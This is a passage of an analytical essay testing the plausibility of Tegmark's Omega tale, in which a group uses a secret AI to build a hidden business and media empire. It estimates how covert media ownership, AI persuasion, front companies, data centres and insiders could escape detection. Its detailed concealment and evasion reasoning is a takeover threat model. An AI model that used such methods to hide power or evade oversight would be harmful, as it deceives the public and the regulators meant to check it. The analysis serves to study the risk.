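The Congress for Cultural Freedom, founded in West Berlin in 1950, brought together anti-communist writers and scholars. It published journals such as *Encounter* and was active in 35 countries at its height. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), an internal CIA history that the agency released in 2025, describes how the CIA created the Congress and paid for most of it. The founding conference had a budget of $50,000, and later payments ran into millions. A few leaders knew where the money came from, but most members didn't.

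The secret lasted about 16 years. The CIA passed its money through foundations, and several of the groups it supported shared the same ones. In 1964, Congressman Wright Patman, who was investigating tax-exempt foundations, named eight that seemed to be passing on CIA money. Two years later, the New York Times linked the agency to the Congress. More details came out through another group, the National Student Association. A fundraiser who had lost his job there took a 50-page memo about its CIA money to *Ramparts*, a little-known political magazine. *Ramparts* then found that the students' funders also had links to the Congress, according to a declassified CIA text. A disgruntled former employee of one group had helped expose another, and the Omegas' channels would run the same risk if they shared a source of money.

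In *Origins of the Congress of Cultural Freedom, 1949-50* (1995), Warner writes that the Congress is widely considered one of the CIA's more daring and effective Cold War operations. But nobody measured what its readers believed before and after, so this is only a reputation. According to Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus*, the standard view since the CIA's role was exposed has been that the agency simply used the Congress to manipulate intellectuals.

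The CIA did influence its client groups, but their members often held views it didn't share. Warner quotes another internal history that calls this variety a weapon against communist uniformity. Its money mostly gave a bigger platform to people who already opposed communism. This kind of influence is fairly easy to hide, because an editor who agrees with the owner needs no orders. It would be less useful to an owner who wanted voters to support seven particular slogans.

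### Russian money for Tenet Media

Tenet Media, an online video company in Tennessee, was much closer to a front company. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly funding and directing it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* puts the sum at nearly $10 million. The money allegedly came through foreign shell companies, and the RT employees used false names. Tenet was active from November 2023 to August 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), and closed within days of the indictment.

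Tenet's presenters were American commentators who already had large audiences. Fortune (2024) reports that prosecutors didn't accuse them of wrongdoing and said some had received false information about the source of the money. The supposed backer, a rich European banker called Eduard Grigoriann, didn't exist.

The videos had over 16 million views on YouTube, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *US authorities indict two RT employees for covertly funding Russian propaganda*. That works out at roughly 60 cents a view, not counting other platforms. View counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. RT's intention is better documented, since the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment quotes RT's editor-in-chief on an "entire empire of covert projects" aimed at Western audiences. But the commentators already held their opinions when Tenet hired them and might have made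 similar videos without it.

### What happened when Sinclair bought the station

The best evidence that owners change coverage comes from local television. In September 2017, Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American company with nearly 200 stations and a conservative reputation, bought 14 more, ten of which had their own news programmes. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain analysed transcripts from 743 stations between June and December of that year. They compared changes in coverage at the newly bought stations with those at other stations in the same areas. This rules out causes that would affect every station in an area, such as a big news story or the politics of local viewers.

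After the sale, the share of airtime about national politics rose by about three percentage points, an increase equal to a quarter of the average station's share, while the share about local politics fell by about 1.5 points. The language also moved to the right. Martin and McCrain measured this by counting phrases that mainly one party uses, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*. The shift was small compared with the differences between members of Congress, but large for local news, where stations sound much alike.

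Few viewers seem to have left the stations that Sinclair bought. These stations lost about 600 households per programme, compared with a typical audience of 25,000, and the loss could have been due to chance. But the data cover only the first few months after the purchase. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households than competitors in the same area, so viewers may react slowly.

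The study suggests how a hidden owner might explain a change in coverage, although Sinclair owned these stations openly. National stories save money because a company can make one and show it on all its stations. Sinclair's new stations even covered the Trump scandals more, which a purely partisan owner probably wouldn't have wanted. An outsider who noticed the new slant could attribute much of it to cost-cutting.

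Showing the same material on every station also makes the common owner easy to spot. In 2018, the website Deadspin edited together clips of dozens of Sinclair presenters reading the same script, and millions of people watched the video. An AI like Prometheus could remove this clue by writing a different story for every station at almost no cost.

### Fox News and the vote

Fox News started in October 1996, and for several years some cable companies carried it while others didn't. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared presidential votes in 9,256 towns in 1996 and 2000. Towns with Fox News swung to the Republicans by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more than similar towns without it. Most people in those towns didn't watch the channel, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it convinced between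 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one measures the audience.

Half a percentage point seldom decides an election, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

The effect seems to have grown with time. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and the economist Ali Yurukoglu used the fact that people watch a channel slightly more if it has a low number on their cable system. Where this led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 points higher. Their model implies that without Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and over six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure relies heavily on the model, since nobody can observe how that election would have gone without the channel.

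A channel with a hidden aim might be more persuasive, because viewers can't allow for a bias they don't know about. But it would have to be subtler than Fox News to keep its reputation for neutrality.

### Arguing with an AI

None of these broadcasters had an AI that was better than people at persuasion, but such AI now exists for text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

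| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most of them later practised against the AI and looked up what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

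The AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost nothing to do with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

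*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is a problem for the Omegas, who want people to trust their news, because rival reporters can check a news channel's broadcasts and catch false claims that might go unnoticed in a private chat.

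### From one conversation to a whole country

A chatbot can answer each person's objections, which a television channel can't, but it first has to get people to talk to it. In the 2026 experiments, participants earned about £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. At that price, ten million conversations would cost £28 million, less than the Omegas' film company earns in a day. Explaining why a company was paying ten million people to discuss government policy would be harder than finding the money.

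The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. If an AI talked once to one in five adults ten months before an election, and the same 1.9 points remained, average opinion in the country would have moved by about 0.4 points on the 100-point scale (0.2 × 1.9). Changing people's opinion of one policy may also do little to change their vote. Frequent conversations could sustain or increase the effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

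The Omegas would also have to keep their audience for years, because changes in opinion may fade when people return to their usual news. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for most of September 2020. The viewers learned things that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their opinions moderated. Once the payments stopped, most went back to their old viewing habits and the effects largely disappeared.

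In an ordinary campaign, each side replies to the other, so if both use equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out. The Omegas, however, have a better AI than anyone else and own channels on both sides of politically divided countries. The economist Andrea Prat has shown why the usual measures of market share can miss this kind of power. Three news sources have equal market shares whether everyone follows all three equally or a different third of the public follows each one, but only in the first case can people compare them. Prat therefore looks at how much of each person's attention an owner has. If the left watched one channel and the right another, the country would seem to have two competing owners, even if both channels belonged to the Omegas.

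A few small news outlets can influence what people talk about by coordinating their coverage, even if they don't change anyone's mind. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to let the researchers choose when groups of outlets would publish articles on the same subject. Over the following week, Twitter posts about the wider policy area increased by a total of about 63% of a normal day's volume. A hidden owner could coordinate outlets in the same way without telling their editors.

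### What media owners have to disclose

European law is stricter about news companies than about most others. Under the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since August 2025, news outlets must make it easy for their audience to find the names of their beneficial owners and of any direct or indirect owners whose shares let them influence the outlet's decisions. Governments must also keep national databases of media owners and assess whether large media mergers threaten pluralism or editorial independence. If Anna bought a French news site, its readers would be entitled to know her name, although they usually couldn't look her up in the general ownership register.

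Anna could still name Berg instead, but that would give reporters a name to investigate.

American rules on media ownership depend on how the news reaches people. Broadcast stations must regularly file public ownership reports, and foreigners need approval to hold more than 25% of a station's parent company. Newspapers and magazines that use a special postal rate must publish their owners' names once a year. These rules don't cover a news channel that exists only online. People who act for a foreign government or company may have to register as foreign agents, and prosecutors accused the two RT employees of conspiring to break this law. That law wouldn't apply to an American team spending its own money, so the Omegas could run free online news in the United States without telling viewers who owned it.

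Disclosing who owns a slanted channel might not make it less persuasive, since Sinclair kept most of its viewers in the short term even though its ownership was public knowledge. Disclosure would be more useful to reporters and regulators, who could see that channels with different names had the same owner.

### Would everyone watch honest news?

The tale assumes that free, well-funded news would win almost everyone's trust. This is partly plausible. Local news is expensive to make, and Martin and McCrain's findings suggest that viewers prefer it to what Sinclair offers. A rich owner who paid for local news in hundreds of towns would probably find an audience.

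But a large budget doesn't guarantee an audience. Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar funds, paid about $500 million for an American cable network and opened a news channel there in 2013. The channel hired hundreds of people, carried few adverts and won awards, but its evening audience stayed in the tens of thousands and it closed in 2016. Many Americans distrusted its owner, which is a reason for an owner to stay hidden. But a secret owner would still have to draw viewers away from the channels they already liked and were used to watching, as Al Jazeera did.

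Some people don't want more news, even for free. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which surveyed 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news. Others want news that supports their side, and might leave the Omegas' partisan channels as these moved toward the centre. Sinclair's new stations kept most of their viewers through a modest shift, but this is weak evidence that a partisan audience would stay through a complete change of direction.

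### Who pays for free news?

Free news makes people wonder who is paying for it. Unexplained money caused trouble for the CIA long before *Ramparts* printed anything. The National Student Association's officers regularly had to explain how students could afford so much foreign travel, and why the generous foundations supporting it wouldn't also fund work at home. According to Warner, members of a rival student group publicly concluded, without any leaked documents, that the association must be taking secret government money because the accounts in its annual reports looked odd.

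The Omegas have a good explanation for how their main channels are funded, because everyone can see that the film company makes a fortune and can afford a public service. To learn more, people would have to ask who owns the film company. It would be harder to explain the channels that supposedly belong to competitors and the consortiums that buy failing rivals, because each needs its own rich backer and a reason to lose money.

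One such backer wouldn't look strange. Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post, which reportedly lost about $100 million in 2024. But if unknown investors in thirty countries all bought news channels and then dropped the adverts, the pattern could attract reporters even if each purchase looked innocent. Reporters at competing channels would be losing their jobs because of these investors, so they would have a strong motive to investigate. Tenet's presenters, who accepted money from an invented banker, had much less reason to ask questions.

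## How large could the project grow before its size gave it away?

Thirty news channels with unexplained owners would be a small part of the Omegas' empire. Three months after its launch, their film company takes in $100 million a day, a rate of $36.5 billion a year. The group has to become far bigger before it is too powerful for any government to stop. Every new company adds to its power but gives outsiders one more thing to notice.

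### From one film company to 1% of the world economy

World output will slightly exceed $128 trillion in 2026, according to the IMF forecast in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). One per cent of that is about $1.28 trillion, or 35 times the film company's revenue, so the group's revenue would have to double just over five times to reach it (2⁵ = 32).

| Revenue equal to | Doubling every 18 days | Doubling every 74 days | Doubling every year |
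|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of world output | 33 days | 4 months | 1.8 years |
| 1% of world output | 92 days | About a year | 5.1 years |
| 10% of world output | 5 months | 1.7 years | 8.5 years |

The fastest pace is the film company's in the tale, and the middle one is how fast Anthropic's revenue grew in the first seven months of 2026. The times in the last column are a little too short, because the world economy would also grow. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of about $158 trillion in 2031, which would add roughly four months to the five-year figure.

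Revenue of $1.28 trillion would overstate the group's share of world output, because economists count only value added, the difference between what a firm sells and what it buys from other firms. A company that sells a battery for $100 after spending $60 on materials and parts adds $40. If that ratio were typical of the group, it would produce about 0.4% of world output rather than 1%, and would need another 1.3 doublings to reach 1%. Sales between its firms would also raise total revenue without making the group any richer.

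The group would still be enormous, with almost twice Walmart's revenue. The Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of American GDP, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. The same share today would be about $130 billion, and at the tale's pace the group's revenue would pass that figure in about a month. Stalin found out about the Manhattan Project even though it had an army to guard it and nothing to sell.

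One advantage of very fast growth is that the group is conspicuously large for only a short time. At the 18-day pace, its revenue is still only 0.1% of world output two months before it reaches 1%. Government statisticians usually need about a month after the end of a quarter to publish their first estimates of output, and the group would more than triple in that month. Anyone who relied on official figures would therefore greatly underestimate its size.

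### Over a thousand companies

A single firm with $1.28 trillion in revenue would be the most closely watched company in the world, so the group would have to split that revenue among many firms. If each firm could take in no more than $1 billion a year, the group would need at least 1,280 of them.

Any of these firms could lead an investigator to the centre. If each firm has an independent chance p of doing so each year, the chance that none of N firms does so in t years is (1 − p)^(N × t). If p is 0.1%, an invented figure, the chance that 1,280 firms all stay hidden for two years is 0.999^2560, or about 8%, compared with 99.8% for a single firm.

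The result depends heavily on p, the yearly risk that any one firm exposes the group, which nobody has measured. If p is 0.01%, the group has a 77% chance of keeping its secret for two years. If p is 1%, the chance is less than one in a hundred billion. For even odds, p would have to be about 1 in 3,700. The historical cases don't help much in estimating p, since Disney, Flannery and Crypto AG are known only because they were eventually found out.

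The calculation also assumes that all 1,280 firms exist from the first day. If the group starts with about 37 firms and adds more as its revenue grows, the relevant number is firm-years, the sum of how long each firm has existed.

| Revenue doubles every | Firm-years before revenue reaches 1% of world output | Chance that no firm has been traced by then, at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 88 | 92% |
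| 74 days | 364 | 70% |
| Year | 1,794 | 17% |

A fast group therefore looks much safer, because most of its firms are only weeks old when it reaches its target. But this result may understate the danger. A company that goes from nothing to $1 billion a year within weeks is likely to attract reporters, so its risk of exposure would be well above that of a company that took a decade. The group also has to stay hidden after reaching 1%, unless it is already too strong to stop.

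With a limit of $10 billion per firm, the group needs only 128 firms, and at the same risk per firm its chance of staying hidden for two years rises from 8% to 77%. But larger firms attract more attention. If a firm with ten times the revenue also has ten times the risk, the group gains nothing from having fewer firms. Splitting into smaller firms helps only if risk grows faster than size, which is plausible for firms big enough to become household names.

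The firms' risks wouldn't be independent either. Suppose each set of 20 firms shares a lawyer and a nominee, so that all 20 are exposed together or not at all. If the yearly chance of exposure is still 0.1% for each set, there are only 64 separate risks, and the group has an 88% chance of getting through two years. If each lawyer is 20 times as likely to be caught because he signs for 20 firms, the chance falls back to about 8%, and the group loses 20 firms at once when a lawyer is caught.

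Links between firms can also expose them when no single firm would. Growing from 37 firms to 1,280, a 35-fold increase, raises the number of possible pairs more than 1,200-fold, from 666 to 818,560. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance per year of someone noticing a connection, the chance of all 1,280 firms going two years without anyone noticing one would be about 19%. An investigator who connected two companies would still be far from finding Anna or the Omegas, but would have a reason to look for a third company.

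### What could connect the companies?

Computing is the most obvious link between the companies, because they all depend on the same AI. A battery firm and a film studio might both use far more computing than similar businesses, or both buy it from a supplier that nobody else seems to use. The Omegas' data centres supposedly sell computing commercially, so an outside customer who tried to rent some could discover that there was never any for sale.

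Payments also connect the companies. Income from the films funds the data centres, the laboratories and the news channels, so large sums have to move from a media company in Manhattan to firms that supposedly have nothing to do with it. The group can present these payments as investments, loans or licence fees, but each needs a contract and an entry in both companies' accounts. A tax inspector could uncover the link by asking why a film studio was lending money to a Finnish maker of solar panels.

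Inventions could be harder to explain than money. Breakthroughs usually come with a history of failed prototypes, conference papers, and former employees who have started competing firms. The Omegas' companies have little of that history, because Prometheus works out the next steps for them. Specialists might think one company with no past failures was lucky, but they would probably find a dozen strange. If patents from firms in unrelated industries relied on the same unpublished effect, a patent examiner might be the first to notice the connection.

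An analyst who added up competitors' losses across industries, instead of looking at one field as the traders in the tale do, could see how much business had moved and which companies had gained it. Many of those companies would also give the same unusual reason for staying off the stock exchange.

Later, nearly all the Omegas' companies openly support the Humanitarian Alliance, which gives an investigator something close to a list of them. Before that, the investigator would have had to work out which firms might belong together. The shared support doesn't prove a connection, since companies from different countries and industries can have honest reasons to support the same charity.

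### Noticing a boom and naming its cause

In Tegmark's tale, people notice the boom but not the group behind it, and they can know that something remarkable is happening without knowing where to look.

In 2026, a boom might be even easier to explain away. In the tale, a small company with a miraculous battery is a surprise. Today the company could credit a publicly available AI instead of the project's secret one, and many people would believe it because AI companies have been promising such inventions for years.

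A statistical search for the group's companies would also flag many innocent ones. Suppose the group owned 1,280 of 1.28 million fast-growing young firms, and a warning sign such as unexplained funding appeared in 90% of its firms and 10% of the others. An investigator who checked them all would get a list of about 1,150 guilty firms and 128,000 innocent ones. Requiring three independent signs of this quality would shorten the list to about 930 guilty firms and 1,280 innocent ones. More than half of the listed firms would still be innocent, and the list wouldn't show who owned the guilty ones.

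To get the name, the investigator would probably need somebody who knew it or a document that showed it, which is how Disney and Flannery were exposed. But a government could act without the name, by requiring every fast-growing company in certain industries to prove who owns it, or every data centre to report its largest customers. Such rules would burden many innocent firms, so politicians would need to be quite worried before imposing them, and in the story most voters are delighted with the boom.

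### Chips and power

The Omegas can give every company a different name, but they still need machines to run Prometheus. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age. They want governments to track the chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that can report their location. The Omegas take two years to make their own hardware, and until then they buy the same equipment as everyone else.

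The largest sites are now extremely large. Epoch AI estimates their computing power in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would be equally powerful. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* gives its ranking and its forecast for 2030:

| Rank | Largest today | H100 equivalents | Largest in 2030 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million | Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 million |
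| 2 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 4.6 million |
| 3 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 million |
| 4 | Pryor, Oklahoma | 637,000 | Hyperion, Louisiana | 4.1 million |
| 5 | Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.7 million |

According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A secret project would have to expand just as fast to keep up with the leaders. Each of the two Stargate sites will cost about $60 billion, which is more than a year and a half of the film company's revenue if it continued at its three-month rate, but only about 17 days of revenue for a group with $1.28 trillion in annual revenue.

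The project could use many small sites instead. A hundred buildings, each with the equivalent of 11,000 H100s, would match Colossus 2. If the chips were actually H100s, each building would need roughly 15 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Training one large model across a hundred distant sites is difficult because the machines have to exchange so much data. Running many copies of a finished model is much easier, and a group that mainly wants its AI to design batteries and write films could run those copies almost anywhere. The chip suppliers would still receive a hundred substantial orders, though they might not realise that the orders came from the same project.

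Electricity use could also reveal the project, since a large new user normally has to ask the local utility for a connection. But developers increasingly build their own power supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas power for this purpose, enough to supply 65% of American homes. A list of grid connections would therefore miss all or part of some very large sites.

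But a project that generates its own electricity has to buy the generators from someone. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from a firm in San Antonio. Newspapers reported the deal even though it didn't involve a utility.

The Omegas run their data centres largely on solar power, which would take up a lot of land. A solar farm needs very roughly six acres per megawatt of capacity and on average delivers about a quarter of that capacity. For each gigawatt supplied around the clock, with some stored for the night, the group would need about 24,000 acres, nearly as much as Disney bought in Florida.

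### Who is looking?

Some organisations now search for large data centres full-time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media or satellite images. They then study satellite images and any available permits, and use models to estimate the site's power, computing capacity and cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the public knew little about the true capacity of these sites before Epoch AI built its database.

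Most of these starting points only work if someone has already mentioned the site, and a secret project wouldn't announce anything. The database also covered only 96 of the largest AI sites as of 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, so it could easily be missing a hundred small buildings.

Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects and data centres, has gone further by identifying an owner who hadn't come forward. Cleanview says it took only a few hours to link a planned 7.65-gigawatt gas power plant in West Texas to Amazon, which later confirmed the report. But the company had spent two and a half years building its tools, and its staff had read tens of thousands of permits, utility filings and other documents in the previous year alone. Amazon was also much easier to identify than the Omegas would be, because it is a famous company that builds many data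 centres and had no reason to deny the plan for long.

Satellite images can also show that a company's claims are false. Fermi America's website claimed that the first stage of construction at its Project Matador was complete, but Cleanview found from the images that none of the data centre buildings had begun to rise. According to Cleanview's *New Look, New Tools*, some of the satellites it uses photograph every place on Earth every five days. A group can't hide a large building from these satellites, so it has to rely on nobody wondering about the building.

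Hiding who is behind a data centre has become harder in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Residents who want to stop a project have a strong reason to find out who is behind it. Local officials have still approved several data centres under code names, so opposition doesn't always come in time.

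### A data centre looks the same whatever it computes

Even someone who found every large data centre in the world wouldn't know which one was running a secret project. Epoch AI counts a site as an AI data centre if it has hardware specialised for AI, and notes that companies may use such sites to experiment on, train or deploy models. Whichever of these a site is used for, from above it looks like a large building with a cooling system. Researchers can estimate how much computing the building can do from its cooling and power supply, but they can't tell what it is computing.

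The owner of a building may not be its user. Epoch AI's table lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, although the two companies compete. A secret project could rent machines from a well-known operator, and only the operator's name would be on the permits.

Outsiders might try to compare an AI company's computing capacity with what its customers need. A large unexplained surplus would suggest that the company was using its machines for something else. But outsiders would need to know how many requests the company answers and how much computing each one takes, and the company publishes neither in enough detail. Even if they found a surplus, the company could be using it for ordinary research.

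Timing makes the project even harder to detect from its size. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An intelligence explosion might take months, so most of the machines would have to be in place before it started. Satellites would have photographed the construction long before there was anything to hide, and the building would look the same once the secret phase began, because only the software would change.

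I find this convincing for a company like OpenBrain, which has customers, investors and a public reason to build enormous data centres, and can switch them to secret research at any time. This helps the Omegas much less, because they start with a single cluster and earn the money for other data centres only later. They would have to build during the secret phase, when their companies were already attracting attention, or rent machines from firms that know how much computing each customer uses. If revenue doubled every 18 days, five doublings would also take only 90 days, far less time than it takes to build a large new site. Prometheus would have to serve a group 35 times as large with the machines it already had, plus whatever it could rent.

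### Discovery by a rival state

Intelligence services have sources that Epoch AI and Cleanview lack, such as intercepted messages and spies, and may respond very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project to protect themselves, perhaps by secretly interfering with a model's training or by bombing the data centre. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already exists among the leading AI powers.

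Hendrycks and colleagues list preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a fairly manageable technical problem, but they put spying on rival AI projects among the "wicked problems", which have no clear solution and require constant adaptation. Sabotage is therefore useful only to a state that has already found the right project and judged how advanced it is, which is the harder task. If the AI is spread over a hundred rented sites, damaging one of them may achieve very little.

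States have also held back when they knew exactly where the danger was. The paper mentions that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. But the Soviet Union and China were large states that could have hit back, whereas the Omegas have no army.

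If front companies hid who owned the data centres, a government couldn't deter the Omegas with threats because it wouldn't know whom to threaten. It could still sabotage a data centre without knowing who owned it, and if the owner on paper were a small company in a third country, it might expect fewer consequences than if it attacked a rival power.

In the Nautilus excerpt, the Omegas' chief executive warns his team that powerful governments would do almost anything to shut the project down, including kidnapping, but would prefer to steal its code. A government that wanted to steal the code would have good reason to keep its discovery of the project secret. The project could then have a rival with the same AI while its companies carried on as before and the public still knew nothing.

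A spy who wanted to find out what a data centre was computing would normally start with the people who work there. In the tale, those people don't know, so the spy would have to get the information from one of the Omegas.

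## How long would the people inside keep the secret?

Most of the Omegas' employees know about only one firm, so secrecy depends less on how many people they employ than on how many know what connects the firms.

### What each person could give away

In Anna's much smaller group, the researchers know what the AI can do but may never have heard of Berg. Berg and the lawyer who drew up his agreement know that Anna owns the companies, but neither needs to know about the AI. Perhaps only Anna and two friends know what the money is for. A researcher who talked to a newspaper could therefore reveal what the AI can do without revealing who owns the companies or what the money is for.

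A tester at Kite Games knows none of this, but she knows that finished games arrive from a development team nobody in the office has met. Nobody told her this was a secret, so she may mention it to anyone. Anna can't warn her to keep quiet without making her curious. The Omegas have the same problem with their marketing staff in Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, who can't reveal the plan but can gossip about their odd employer.

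### Grimes's formula

The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret for decades. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that any insider can leak the secret, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak ends it. If N people know, and each has a chance p of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this figure as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The chance that the secret has come out after t years is then

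L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes's preferred value of p, the chance that any one member exposes the secret in a given year, is 4.09 in a million. If 50 people know, the yearly rate of exposure is about 0.0002, and the chance of exposure within ten years is 0.2%. If 10,000 people know, the rate is about 0.04 and the ten-year chance is 33%. Grimes calculates that a group can have at most 1,257 members if it wants to keep its ten-year risk below 5%.

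This version of the formula holds only while N stays the same. Grimes originally also used it for groups whose members die or leave, by setting N to the number remaining at time t. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a reader comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that some of the resulting curves fell over time, which is impossible for the probability that a secret has already come out. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the product of time and rate for these shrinking groups with an integral, which adds up the changing rate over the period.

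In one of his examples, 5,000 people share a secret, p is 5 in a million, and half of the group disappears every ten years. In the original curve, the chance of exposure peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell. In the corrected curve, which uses the integral, it keeps rising towards about 30%.

A secret project is more likely to grow than to shrink. As long as p is small, the risk depends roughly on person-years, the total time that all the insiders have known the secret. If a project starts with 50 insiders and grows steadily to 10,000 over ten years, it has about half as many person-years as one that had 10,000 from the start, so its chance of exposure is about 18% instead of 33%.

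The corrected model has another flaw. Its yearly rate can't exceed 1, however many people know, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 63%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same model but counts in weeks, which gives much earlier exposure for very large groups. In the 2016 paper, a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees takes 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Counting in weeks shortens this to about 55 weeks. For a group of 50, like the Omegas, the choice of unit makes practically no difference.

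### Where the 4 in a million comes from

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets. He assumed that in each case the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out, and solved the formula for p.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the NSA, an American intelligence agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
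| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The 30,000 people are the NSA's entire staff, though far fewer can have known about the programme. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers, which make each person look more discreet, to show that even very discreet conspirators would fail. This makes his argument cautious, but it is dangerous for Anna because she might conclude that her insiders are less likely to leak than they are. If, to take an invented number, only 300 people at the NSA had known, p would be about 409 in a million.

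The highest and lowest of his three estimates give very different risks over ten years:

| People who know | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 99.99% |

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the size of an institution is not even a rough guide to how many of its people know a secret. He also thinks the three cases differ too much to support a general estimate. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals. All three secrets came out, as did Disney's land purchases and Crypto AG, and relying on exposed secrets may make p look too high. Counting too many insiders makes p look too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

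Hagen also reports an objection from the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in a conspiracy. Edward Snowden at the NSA, Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI found out through their work and objected. Anna may therefore have less to fear from her friends than from an accountant at Northlight who wonders where the money comes from. The formula doesn't include him until he finds out, and Anna can't count how many people like him she employs.

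A single leak often doesn't end a secret. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also disclosed relevant information. Newspapers covered some of this, but the surveillance became an acknowledged fact only when Snowden produced documents in 2013. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals sent an editorial to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but nothing happened.

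An Omega who told a reporter that an AI had made the famous films would be repeating a rumour that the group's spokespeople had already denied. Ownership papers or a recording of Prometheus at work would be much harder to dismiss. An insider who wanted to be believed would have to collect this evidence first, which would take time and increase the risk of getting caught.

### Replacing people with AI

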